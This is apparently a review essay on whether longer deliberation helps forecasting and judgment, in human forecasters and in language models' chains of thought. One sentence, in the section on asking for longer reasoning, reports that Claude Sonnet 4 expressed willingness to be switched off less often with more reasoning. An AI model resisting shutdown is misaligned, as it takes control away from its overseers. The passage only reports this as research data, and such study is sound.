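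Good written reasoning may be a mark of good forecasters rather than the cause of their accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers randomly assigned to probability training with 199 who had no training. The trained group used more statistics and facts in their rationales, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. This conflicts with the benefit Mellers and colleagues found. The newer analysis has a smaller sample and leaves out returning forecasters, so it could have missed a modest effect. Training probably helps somewhat, but less reliably than the early results suggested.

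### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Sales forecasts provide a direct test of whether people should overrule a formula. Software predicts next month's sales of each product, and managers then adjust some of the predictions, perhaps because they know about a coming promotion. Company records contain the original prediction, the adjusted one and the actual sales, so researchers can see whether each adjustment made the prediction more accurate. This is close to the evidence on broken-leg cases that Grove and Meehl lacked in 1996.

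In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

An earlier version of the research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives figures for the three companies, all manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

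| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, formula | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error, after adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Mean error, formula | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean error, after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| In the right direction, smaller half | 55% | 63% |
| In the right direction, larger half | 74% | 79% |

Upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean error, because some were far too optimistic. A company that can absorb an occasional large mistake might keep making these adjustments, but one that would be left with a warehouse of unsold goods should not.

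Upward and downward adjustments together reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, say that banning upward adjustments would have raised the improvement to over 20 points. That figure seems to apply only to the forecasts that managers lowered. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain would be about 9 points, still much better than 3.6.

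At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments doubled the mean error. This was partly because staff were often estimating how much stock would cover unusually high demand, rather than forecasting the most likely sales.

Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments do better because managers need a good reason to risk one. Forecasters often make small adjustments to show they are doing something. Even harmless tweaks took up staff time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours.

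More recent evidence is less favorable to the managers. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did well, but the paper found little evidence that managers made good use of facts the formula lacked. They often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Managers can improve on a formula, but having a stated reason for overruling it doesn't guarantee that they will.

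### Fast and slow decisions

None of these field records shows how long a forecaster should spend on one prediction. Moritz, Siemsen and Kremer (2014), in *Judgmental forecasting*, studied this in a laboratory by having people predict the next values of a series. Errors were larger when people decided very quickly or very slowly. People who scored well on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting but wrong first answers, also made smaller errors, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

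A summary from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School treats very slow answers as a sign of overthinking, but people could just as well have been slow because they were confused or found a series difficult. The researchers also found that changing people's decision speed could improve their forecasts, which is better evidence that speed matters. Still, extending a series of numbers is a narrow task, and a good pace for it is little guide to how long to research an election.

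### When experience teaches

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable enough to learn.

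Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition well, which helps explain Tetlock's results. Tournament forecasters at least received clear scores within months. Mellers and colleagues note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all receive clear, repeated feedback, are also well calibrated.

Sales managers see results every month, but that isn't enough if they can't connect those results to the reasons for their forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies kept effective records of why managers adjusted forecasts. When the conditions aren't met, a base rate is a safer starting point than intuition.

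### Kinds of deliberation that help

Deliberation helps most when it adds information that a first impression lacks, such as a comparison case, a teammate's knowledge or recent news. The evidence for teamwork is the strongest because it comes from random assignment. Overruling a formula can also help, especially when a manager has good reason to lower its forecast substantially.

The amount of time seems to matter less. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and untrained ones 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Among regular participants who worked alone, the trained group still scored about 7% better. If training caused the improvement, it did so by changing how people used their time.

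## Experiments that switch a model's reasoning on, off or longer

Experiments that change how much a language model reasons have found very large gains on some tasks and clear losses on others. Nearly all of them use exam problems, puzzles and other questions with known answers, so they can show whether reasoning ever makes a model worse, but not whether it makes forecasts worse.

"More reasoning" can also mean either lengthening a single chain of thought or collecting several complete answers and combining them, for example by a vote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these two methods. If a single chain begins with a misreading, the model recovers only if it corrects the mistake later in that chain, whereas with a vote, other attempts may begin better. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra computation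 works best when it produces varied attempts at a problem and there is a reliable way to choose among them, and length by itself does not improve answers. Most of the experiments below lengthen or remove a single chain.

### Gains in mathematics and science

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, compared reasoning models' ordinary answers with forced answers, which the models gave with their chain of thought left empty. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students, reasoning raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3 from 25.0% to 58.3% and that of InternS1, another open model, from 11.1% to 38.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 gained 19 percentage points and InternS1 gained 27.

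Forced answers may exaggerate the benefit, because developers trained these models to reason first and an empty chain is an unusual starting point. But this is unlikely to explain gains this large. In a long calculation, a model that writes down intermediate results can use them in the next step. Caldarella and colleagues also cite earlier work that found gains in writing code, where the same explanation would apply.

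Reasoning helps less when there is little to work out. On questions about science diagrams, five models that can read images each gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points from reasoning. But one of the five, R1-VL, gained 27 points on a set of visual mathematics problems.

### Six tasks that people do worse after thinking

Liu and colleagues looked for failures by giving models much larger versions of six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. They tested mostly ordinary language models, which they told either to answer immediately or to reason first. The table shows the three models that did all six tasks, with the result for immediate answers before each arrow and the result with reasoning after it.

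| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings with a hidden pattern, % right | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Matching faces, % right | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Labels with exceptions, rounds needed to learn them | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting contradictions (one of three datasets), % right | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
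| Tilting cups of water, % right | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing among similar apartments, % right | 47 → 45 | 50 → 62 | 35 → 50 |
| Choosing when one apartment is clearly best, % right | 80 → 87 | 81 → 95 | 72 → 84 |

In the first task, a model received 15 letter strings that followed an artificial grammar and judged whether a new string followed it too. Guessing would get 50% right. Reasoning lowered accuracy for seven of the eight models tested with and without it. GPT-4o lost 23 points, and the other six lost between 2 and 9.

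In one published transcript, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, then rejected a valid string because it had six. Nine of the 15 examples had only five or six letters. A model that answers immediately doesn't write down a miscount like this and then rely on it. If such mistakes were common, reasoning did harm on this task partly through miscounting, and not only because a grammar is hard to put into words.

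The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% of 440 problems right, while GPT-4o got 94.0% right without reasoning. The researchers compared the two because they couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning. They also ran GPT-4o with and without reasoning on a set of 440 problems. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 62.5%, so most of the gap also appears within a single model. The drop on all 4,400 problems was smaller, at 23 points, and is the better estimate.

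For the face task, a model saw a picture of a face and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces fitted the same verbal description, such as a young woman with short, curly brown hair. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of all six models tested, although one of the drops could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues explain the drops by saying that words describe faces badly. But they also tested 100 easier problems in which the five candidates had different descriptions, so a verbal description was enough to tell them apart. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on these from 61% to 32%, a much bigger drop than in the original task. If the limits of language were the whole explanation, the drop should have been smaller.

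In the third task, a model sorted ten vehicles into two groups, learned which answers were right, and tried again for up to 15 rounds. One feature predicted the correct group for about 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had its own license plate, so a model could sort them all correctly by looking up the plates in earlier feedback. Without reasoning, GPT-4o reached a perfect score by the second or third round. With reasoning, it kept sorting by the feature that was usually right and stayed at about eight out of ten. Reasoning no longer hurt its score when the researchers firmly told it to match the plates.

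It would be odd to count this failure against a forecaster, because the task rewards memorizing old cases. Memorized license plates don't help with a vehicle that hasn't appeared before, but the general rule would be right about 80% of the time. A model that reasoned its way to the rule would therefore be better prepared for new vehicles.

Reasoning did no consistent harm on the other three tasks. It greatly helped GPT-4o judge whether two statements contradict each other, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done best without reasoning, mostly got somewhat worse. In the cup task, where models judged how much water would make two tilted cups spill at the same angle, reasoning made no clear difference to any of them.

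Reasoning usually helped models choose an apartment. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which often reasoned at length and then failed to give an answer. The best apartment was defined as the one whose features had the highest total score, using ratings GPT-4o had produced earlier. The task was therefore a simple sum, and a chain of thought let the models work through it.

### Which human limits carry over to models

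Liu and colleagues explain the split by asking why thinking hurts people on each task. Some of the reasons concern language. Words describe faces and complicated letter patterns poorly, and people who explain things in words tend to look for simple general rules. A model that reasons in text should have the same limitations.

Other reasons concern the human participants. In the original apartment study, participants saw 48 statements for four seconds each and then relied on memory, while a model has every statement in its context throughout. The people who judged contradictions had no training in logic, but models have learned from a great deal of text about it. In the cup task, people do better when they imagine tilting the cup than when they reason in words. Models have no bodily experience of tilting cups, so they don't lose that advantage by reasoning in words.

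The account is sensible and would be useful if it predicted failures on new tasks, but six tasks are little evidence for it, and the easier face task fits it badly. Liu and colleagues also compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier review of chain-of-thought studies. They drew 50 results at random from the review 100,000 times, and no draw had an average loss as large as theirs. Human failures therefore seem to be a good place to look for model failures. But the 50 results are not independent, because they come from the same six tasks. Nor can we use them to estimate how often reasoning does harm in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the tasks in the hope of finding harm.

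All the models in the study date from 2024, and only o1-preview was trained to reason at length. Such training could have removed some of these failures in newer models or added new ones, so those models need their own tests.

### Newer models with thinking switched on

Many current models have a thinking mode that users can turn on and off. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) includes a palindrome test that is fairly similar to Liu and colleagues' letter-string test. Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each of 800 strings reads the same in both directions, with zero, one or four solved examples in the prompt.

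| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples but hurt when it included some. With four examples, nearly all the extra errors came from rejecting real palindromes. Larni and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought mainly adds variation on tasks a model can almost solve without one. That doesn't explain why thinking helped when there were no examples. A second model, Gemma4-31B, scored almost the same with thinking on or off on this task and three other easy ones. The study tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

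*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested larger commercial models on 100 trick questions that most adults should find easy. In one, a person has to return a rental car to an office across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

On some types of question, the models did worse with thinking on. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. Tang concludes that the models sometimes talk themselves out of a correct first answer, but the evidence is weak. Each type has only five questions, and although the paper describes ten runs of each question, its percentages and its total of 300 responses per model are consistent with three runs. A loss of 26.7 points would then be four answers out of 15.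 With 20 types of question and two models, a few losses of that size could easily appear by chance.

The harm also appears in models released after 2024, but the evidence for it is narrow. The palindrome result is the more convincing because it comes from one model tested on several hundred strings, but even there, whether reasoning helped or hurt depended on the prompt.

### Asking for longer reasoning

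Users more often adjust how much a model reasons than turn its reasoning off altogether. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as the chain of reasoning gets longer, varying its length in two ways.

The first method was to request a given amount of reasoning. For Claude and the open models, the researchers included in the prompt a phrase such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger requests produced longer reasoning, but the relationship was modest.

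In the second method, the researchers collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

Their simplest task was counting, and the answer was always two. They might tell the model that you have an apple and an orange, insert up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code, and then ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning, but as the requested reasoning budget grew, its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was stable with the mathematical distractions and improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code.

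The chains of thought suggest that models were distracted because they tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt. They sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distraction. This resembles the dilution effect in people, and both may be excusable because a fact in a question is usually there for a reason.

A related test used questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, the researchers told models that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and began solving it. When asked to use a given reasoning budget, o3 did better with more distractions, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

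The researchers also used 200 logic puzzles in which a model fills in a grid from verbal clues. As they requested longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, while DeepSeek R1's fell. The results for o3 were too noisy to show a trend except on the largest grids, the only ones without irrelevant clues, where its accuracy improved. When they did not control the length, longer answers were less accurate for all three models.

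Across nine models, with the grade-prediction task included, performance rose with longer reasoning in some cases, fell in others, and in many was flat or too noisy to classify. Gema and colleagues designed most of the tasks to bring out failures. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. In a separate set of safety questions, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% with little reasoning to 47% with a lot, but no other model showed the same consistent decline.

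The results support only the limited claim that some models get worse at some easy questions when a user asks for longer reasoning and the prompt contains distractions. Telling a model to "think harder" also hints that the question is difficult, which is misleading when the question is easy. Part of the harm may therefore come from the hint rather than the extra text.

### Why long answers are often wrong

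A more serious problem with comparing a model's naturally short and long answers is that an early mistake may itself make an answer longer, as the model runs into contradictions and tries to resolve them. Long answers could then be wrong more often even if their length didn't cause the errors.

Suppose a model reads a question correctly in eight attempts out of ten, and in those attempts it writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other two, it misreads the question, writes 3,000 tokens trying to make sense of it, and is right 40% of the time. The long answers are 50 percentage points less accurate than the short ones. But if the long attempts would have been right only 20% of the time when stopped at 1,000 tokens, a user who saw this pattern and capped all reasoning at that length would lower the model's overall accuracy from 80% to 76%.

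Gema and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so hard questions can't create the pattern by themselves, but some attempts at a question are still better than others. That difference seems to matter in their results. On counting questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Accuracy didn't collapse like this when they requested different reasoning budgets. On the logic puzzles, accuracy also declined more when models set their own reasoning length. They take this to mean that models are more prone to overthinking when they control the length, but the same pattern would appear if bad attempts tended to run long.

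Results from requested budgets are therefore better evidence, because the researcher rather than the model decided which attempts would be longer. By that standard, asking for more reasoning did make Claude Opus 4 worse at counting, but it may not have caused the collapse in DeepSeek R1's counting.

A similar caution applies to studies that compare problems of different lengths. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves, where one error ruins the answer. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues argue that errors become more likely as the chain grows. If the chance of an error starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, a model will complete ten steps without error about 77% of the time and 30 steps about 34% of the time,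 close to the measured results.

This is a good account of why long exact calculations fail. But a puzzle that needs 30 moves can't be solved in ten, so the decline isn't a reason to cut the reasoning short. Letting the models run programs did help. With tools, twelve models solved between 76% and 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% when they reasoned in text alone.

### Correct answers that models abandon

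If longer reasoning can do harm, a model should sometimes reach the right answer and then lose it. Caldarella and colleagues looked for such cases by cutting each chain of thought at every line break, adding a sentence that made the model answer at once, and recording whether that interim answer was right. This showed whether the model had ever reached the correct answer and whether it still gave that answer at the end.

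| Model and test | Forced answer | Full reasoning | Right at some point | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |

On these figures, Qwen3 would have scored nearly 92% on the mathematics competition if someone had stopped it at the right moment every time, which would require already knowing the answers. The figures also count lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that made five independent random guesses during a chain would hit the right option at least once in 76% of cases, and with ten guesses in 94%. Real interim answers are not random, but a model that wavers between options can still look as if it had found the right answer and then abandoned it.

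Caldarella and colleagues reply that image-reading models abandoned correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This supports their case, though the open-ended questions may also have been harder. The AIME results are more persuasive because luck can hardly account for a third of the problems when the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model might still produce the right number as one of several candidates without a good reason to prefer it. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so the percentages are rough.

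A fairer test uses a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the true answer. The researchers tried one on the models that read images, ending the chain once the interim answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Stopping after five unchanged steps cut the average chain length by about half and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, while stopping after two lowered it to 63.2%. Models do abandon correct answers, but stopping them sooner lost more correct answers than it saved.

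Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that when a model reviews an answer it has already stated, it mostly confirms it. This is compatible with Caldarella and colleagues' finding, because they extracted answers from unfinished reasoning, before the model had proposed any. The correct answers that were later lost were therefore more like lucky guesses than conclusions the model abandoned.

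A third study should carry little weight. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced models to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever they would have stopped. On 60 AIME problems, a version of DeepSeek R1 improved from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. The large early gain agrees with other work. The later fall amounts to about half a problem, which is impossible if each problem was run only once, as the paper seems to describe. The counts of abandoned answers are also inconsistent. The paper lists 31 changes from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, but 79 between 12,000 and 16,000, which is part of the same range.

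### Errors that vary from run to run

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that makes the same mistake every time from one that makes a different mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by running each question at least 30 times. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. As in the earlier example of the judge who gave different probabilities to identical parolees, variance is noise, and bias includes the effect of consistently wrong weights. The researchers then calculated what share of the total error was noise.

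The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety tasks. Where models reasoned longer, noise made up a larger share of their errors. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Noise still made up a clearly larger share of the errors in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

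When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of noise went down. So although they summarize their results by saying that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, the length itself may not cause the noise. Attempts that wander may run long, as in the counting and logic tasks, while a larger budget gives an attempt more room to recover.

A model can improve even as noise makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose reasoning lowers a model's squared bias from 0.10 to 0.02 and its variance, or noise, from 0.05 to 0.04. Its total error falls from 0.15 to 0.06, but the share due to noise doubles from a third to two-thirds because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

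The distinction matters to users because noise is the easier part to reduce. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers lowered the share of noise, much as averaging helped with Goldberg's clinicians. If Claude Opus 4 miscounts the fruit in one attempt out of seven, a vote among several attempts will nearly always give the right answer. Voting will not help if a model treats the birthday question as a paradox every time.

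## Models predicting from a fixed list of cues

Sarbin's counselors predicted students' grades in 1939. In 2025, Gema and colleagues gave reasoning models nearly the same task, using a short list of facts about each student. Among studies that vary how much the judge deliberates, theirs is the closest to the old contests between experts and formulas. Some of the models predicted worse when they reasoned for longer, and their predictions show which cues misled them.

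### Grades from daily habits

The researchers took 500 students from a public dataset. A model received each student's daily hours of study, sleep, socializing, physical activity and extracurricular activities, plus their stress level and gender. It predicted a grade between 0 and 10.

Study hours were the best cue, with a correlation of .73 with grades. A linear rule that used only study hours would account for about 53% of the variation in grades (0.73²), and its root mean square error would be about a third smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for everyone. But setting the rule's weight and intercept requires past grades. The models saw none in the basic version of the task, so they had to rely on what they already knew about students.

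Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave study hours roughly the right weight. As the researchers requested more reasoning, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, physical activity and stress, and its errors grew. The correlation between its predictions and the real grades also fell, so the larger errors did not come just from predicting too low a grade for every student. In the lens model, this worse weighting of the cues corresponds to a lower *G*.

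One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. His actual grade was 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 after a short chain of thought and 5 after a long one. In both chains, the model treated nine hours of exercise as alarming and inferred that he must be exhausted.

The student may not actually exercise nine hours a day, although that figure looks like a broken-leg case. In four student records among the paper's examples, the five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, which leaves no time for meals or travel. "Physical activity" may be the time left over after the other four. Claude Opus 4 added up the hours in both chains and concluded only that the total made sense.

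Stress may also have been misleading. In the paper's examples, students with high stress had grades between 8.4 and 9.3, while two with moderate stress had 7.3 and 7.8, presumably because the stressed students studied more. A model that assumes stress lowers grades would then use the cue in the wrong direction. A human teacher might make the same assumption, so the task partly tests whether a judge can guess the quirks of one dataset.

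Four of the nine models tested (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) got worse as the researchers requested more reasoning. Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four showed no clear trend. DeepSeek R1's decline deserves less weight because the model sometimes answered with the student's ID number instead of a grade. The researchers capped each error at 1,000 points, but a single capped error among 1,500 answers would still add about 0.67 to the average error, and they counted a change of 0.05 as a trend if it was statistically clear.

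The effect was weaker when models set their own reasoning length. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did clearly worse in their longer answers. Setting the length for a model is normally a better way to test whether longer reasoning causes worse predictions, but here the prompt also required models to use their whole reasoning budget. A model that had already considered study hours could then do little except discuss the weaker cues. Claude Opus 4's predictions worsened less when the prompt said it didn't have to use the whole budget. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from making a model continue after it has run out of useful things to consider.

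### Adding worked cases

In another version of the task, the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades. Every model became more accurate, and only o3-mini's predictions still got worse with longer reasoning.

The chains of thought suggest that models looked for the most similar students and adjusted from their grades. For a student whose real grade was 8.98, Claude Opus 4 found a close match who also had 8.98. It predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 after a long chain. The cases also show what grades are typical, which would make a prediction as low as 5 less likely. Claude Opus 4's predictions also followed study hours more closely, so the cases did more than correct the general level of its predictions.

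People in lens model experiments gained little from seeing outcomes alone. Models may gain more because all the cases stay in the prompt, so they can compare cases directly instead of learning from one at a time.

But the cases have to come from the right population. Gema and colleagues altered the data so that study time correlated positively with grades across all students (.63) but negatively within each subgroup (about −.96). The models' errors were between 0.2 and 0.25 when the worked cases came from the student's own subgroup, between 0.5 and 0.65 when they came from a mixture of subgroups, and between 1.2 and 1.5 when they came from a different subgroup. Longer reasoning made no difference to these results.

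### Learning from a whole table

If 16 cases help, a model might learn good weights from a few hundred. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) put a full set of training cases into Claude Opus 4.6's prompt and asked it to classify new ones without running code. They compared it with eight standard methods, including logistic regression (a linear rule for yes-or-no outcomes) and nearest neighbors (which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases).

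Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.42 across 11 datasets, on a scale where 0 means always predicting the most common outcome and 1 means matching the best standard method. The researchers then made versions of each dataset with different numbers of columns, where each column was a random mixture of the original cues. As the number of columns grew, the standard methods stayed level or improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. With about 16 columns or more, it mostly did no better than always predicting the most common outcome.

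When one of as many as 60 columns contained the answer, the model could still find and copy it. So its difficulty was in combining cues rather than reading them, much as Dawes said of people. With only two columns, its predictions agreed with a nearest-neighbor rule at 91% of the points tested. This fits the grade task, where models also relied on similar cases. Looking for a similar case works well with two cues, but with many it is hard to tell which cases are similar in the ways that matter.

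The test is harsh because a random mixture of cues has no meaning, so a model can't use its general knowledge about, say, study and grades. It is also harsh because, in practice, a model that can run code could fit a regression itself. Garnelo and Czarnecki have an interest in the result, because they helped develop a competing model built for tables.

*Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) reports more favorable results. GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1 and other models classified cases well from small tables but predicted quantities poorly. Memorization could inflate some such results. When Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every labeled example of one category from several famous datasets, Claude Opus 4.6 still gave new cases that category's label, which it could only have known from its own training. They excluded those datasets from their main tests.

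### Models against regression

People usually ask a language model for a prediction because nobody has collected training cases. Comparing the model with regression then shows how much better their predictions would be if they had data.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale from facts such as income, health, employment and country. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were each off by 1.57, Gemma 3 27B by 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku by an amount between those two figures.

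The regression had an advantage because it learned its weights from about 51,000 respondents to the same survey. All four models gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three also gave education too much weight. The models nearly ignored differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, other countries actually ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of half a point or less.

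Pataranutaporn and colleagues think that models rely too much on how people talk about a subject. For example, people often present education as a route to a good life, although education adds little once income and health are known. To test this, they gave the models invented research findings about absurd cues, such as having a dinosaur companion, then described people in wording that fell between two of these cues. Three models' predictions shifted gradually with the wording. But a person with no other information might reasonably do the same, so this is weak evidence about why the models misjudged real cues such as education.

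In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) make the comparison in a more useful unit, the number of training cases a formula needs before it predicts as well as a language model that has seen none. If *e*ₙ is the formula's average error after training on *n* cases and *e* is the language model's error, the measure is the smallest *n* for which *e*ₙ ≤ *e*. They used GPT-4 and a large American household survey from 2021. The table gives lower bounds on this number, at 95% confidence, for a regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

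| What GPT-4 predicted | GPT-4's error | Cases needed, regression | Cases needed, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning or renting a home | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean square) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

GPT-4's general knowledge was as useful as data from hundreds of cases for predicting home ownership and perhaps useless for predicting smoking, although its error rates for the two were almost the same. The base rate probably explains this. A formula fitted to only one person can do little except predict that person's answer for everyone. If 13% of people smoke, such a formula will be wrong about 23% of the time on average (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), the same as GPT-4. Always predicting "doesn't smoke" would be wrong only 13% of the time, so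 GPT-4 may have predicted smoking worse than the base rate alone.

The prompt may have contributed to the poor result, since it instructed GPT-4 to imagine being the person and answer the survey question. Asking for the probability that such a person smokes might have worked better.

None of these comparisons with regression varied how much a model reasoned. They show that models often weight cues poorly, but not whether more reasoning would correct the weights. The models in the life satisfaction and household studies are also several generations old.

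### Leaving the addition to a formula

Case readers in one study from Meehl's 1954 book did better when they only judged the cues and a formula combined them, and the same might be true of models. Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *LLAMADRS* with 25 open models, 16 of them reasoning models.

The models read transcripts of 541 interviews with psychiatric patients and rated how depressed each patient was. The scale has ten items, such as reduced sleep and pessimistic thoughts, each scored from 0 to 6, for a total of 0 to 60. Each model either gave the total directly or scored the items separately, in which case the researchers added up the scores. The table shows the average difference from a trained clinical rater's total.

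| Model | Direct total | Item scores added up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Next, without reasoning | 8.88 | 4.30 |
| Qwen 3 Next, with reasoning | 5.90 | 4.31 |
| GPT OSS 120B, with reasoning | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 21.09 | 4.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model | 5.53 | 3.80 |

The two versions of Qwen 3 Next provide the best comparison. Reasoning reduced the error by about a third when the model predicted the total directly, but it made no difference when a formula added up the model's item scores. Using the formula also helped more than reasoning did. Reasoning models often tried to score and add the items in their chain of thought, but their totals were still less accurate than the researchers' sums.

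Some reasoning models ran out of space before giving an answer, and the researchers counted each missing or invalid total as an error of 60 points. This penalty accounts for only about 4 of QwQ's 21 points. GPT OSS 120B averaged less than one invalid total per run, so its improvement must have other causes.

This comparison tests more than how cues are combined, because the inputs also differed. To score each item, a model received a detailed definition and only the relevant part of the interview, whereas to estimate the total directly, it received the whole transcript and an overview of the scale. The total is also the sum of the items by definition, so an equally weighted sum is guaranteed to be the right formula, a guarantee that doesn't exist when predicting whether a patient will recover.

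The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to see when reasoning helped Qwen 3 Next score single items. The table shows its average error per item.

| What the prompt included | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and worked examples | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Definitions only | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Worked examples only | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.97 |

In the depression task, reasoning clearly helped only when the prompt had neither definitions nor examples. But in the grade task, reasoning did the most harm when the prompt gave no guidance. One possible explanation is that a model can recall the rules of the depression scale while reasoning, because the scale is a published instrument, but can't recall how stress relates to grades in one particular dataset.

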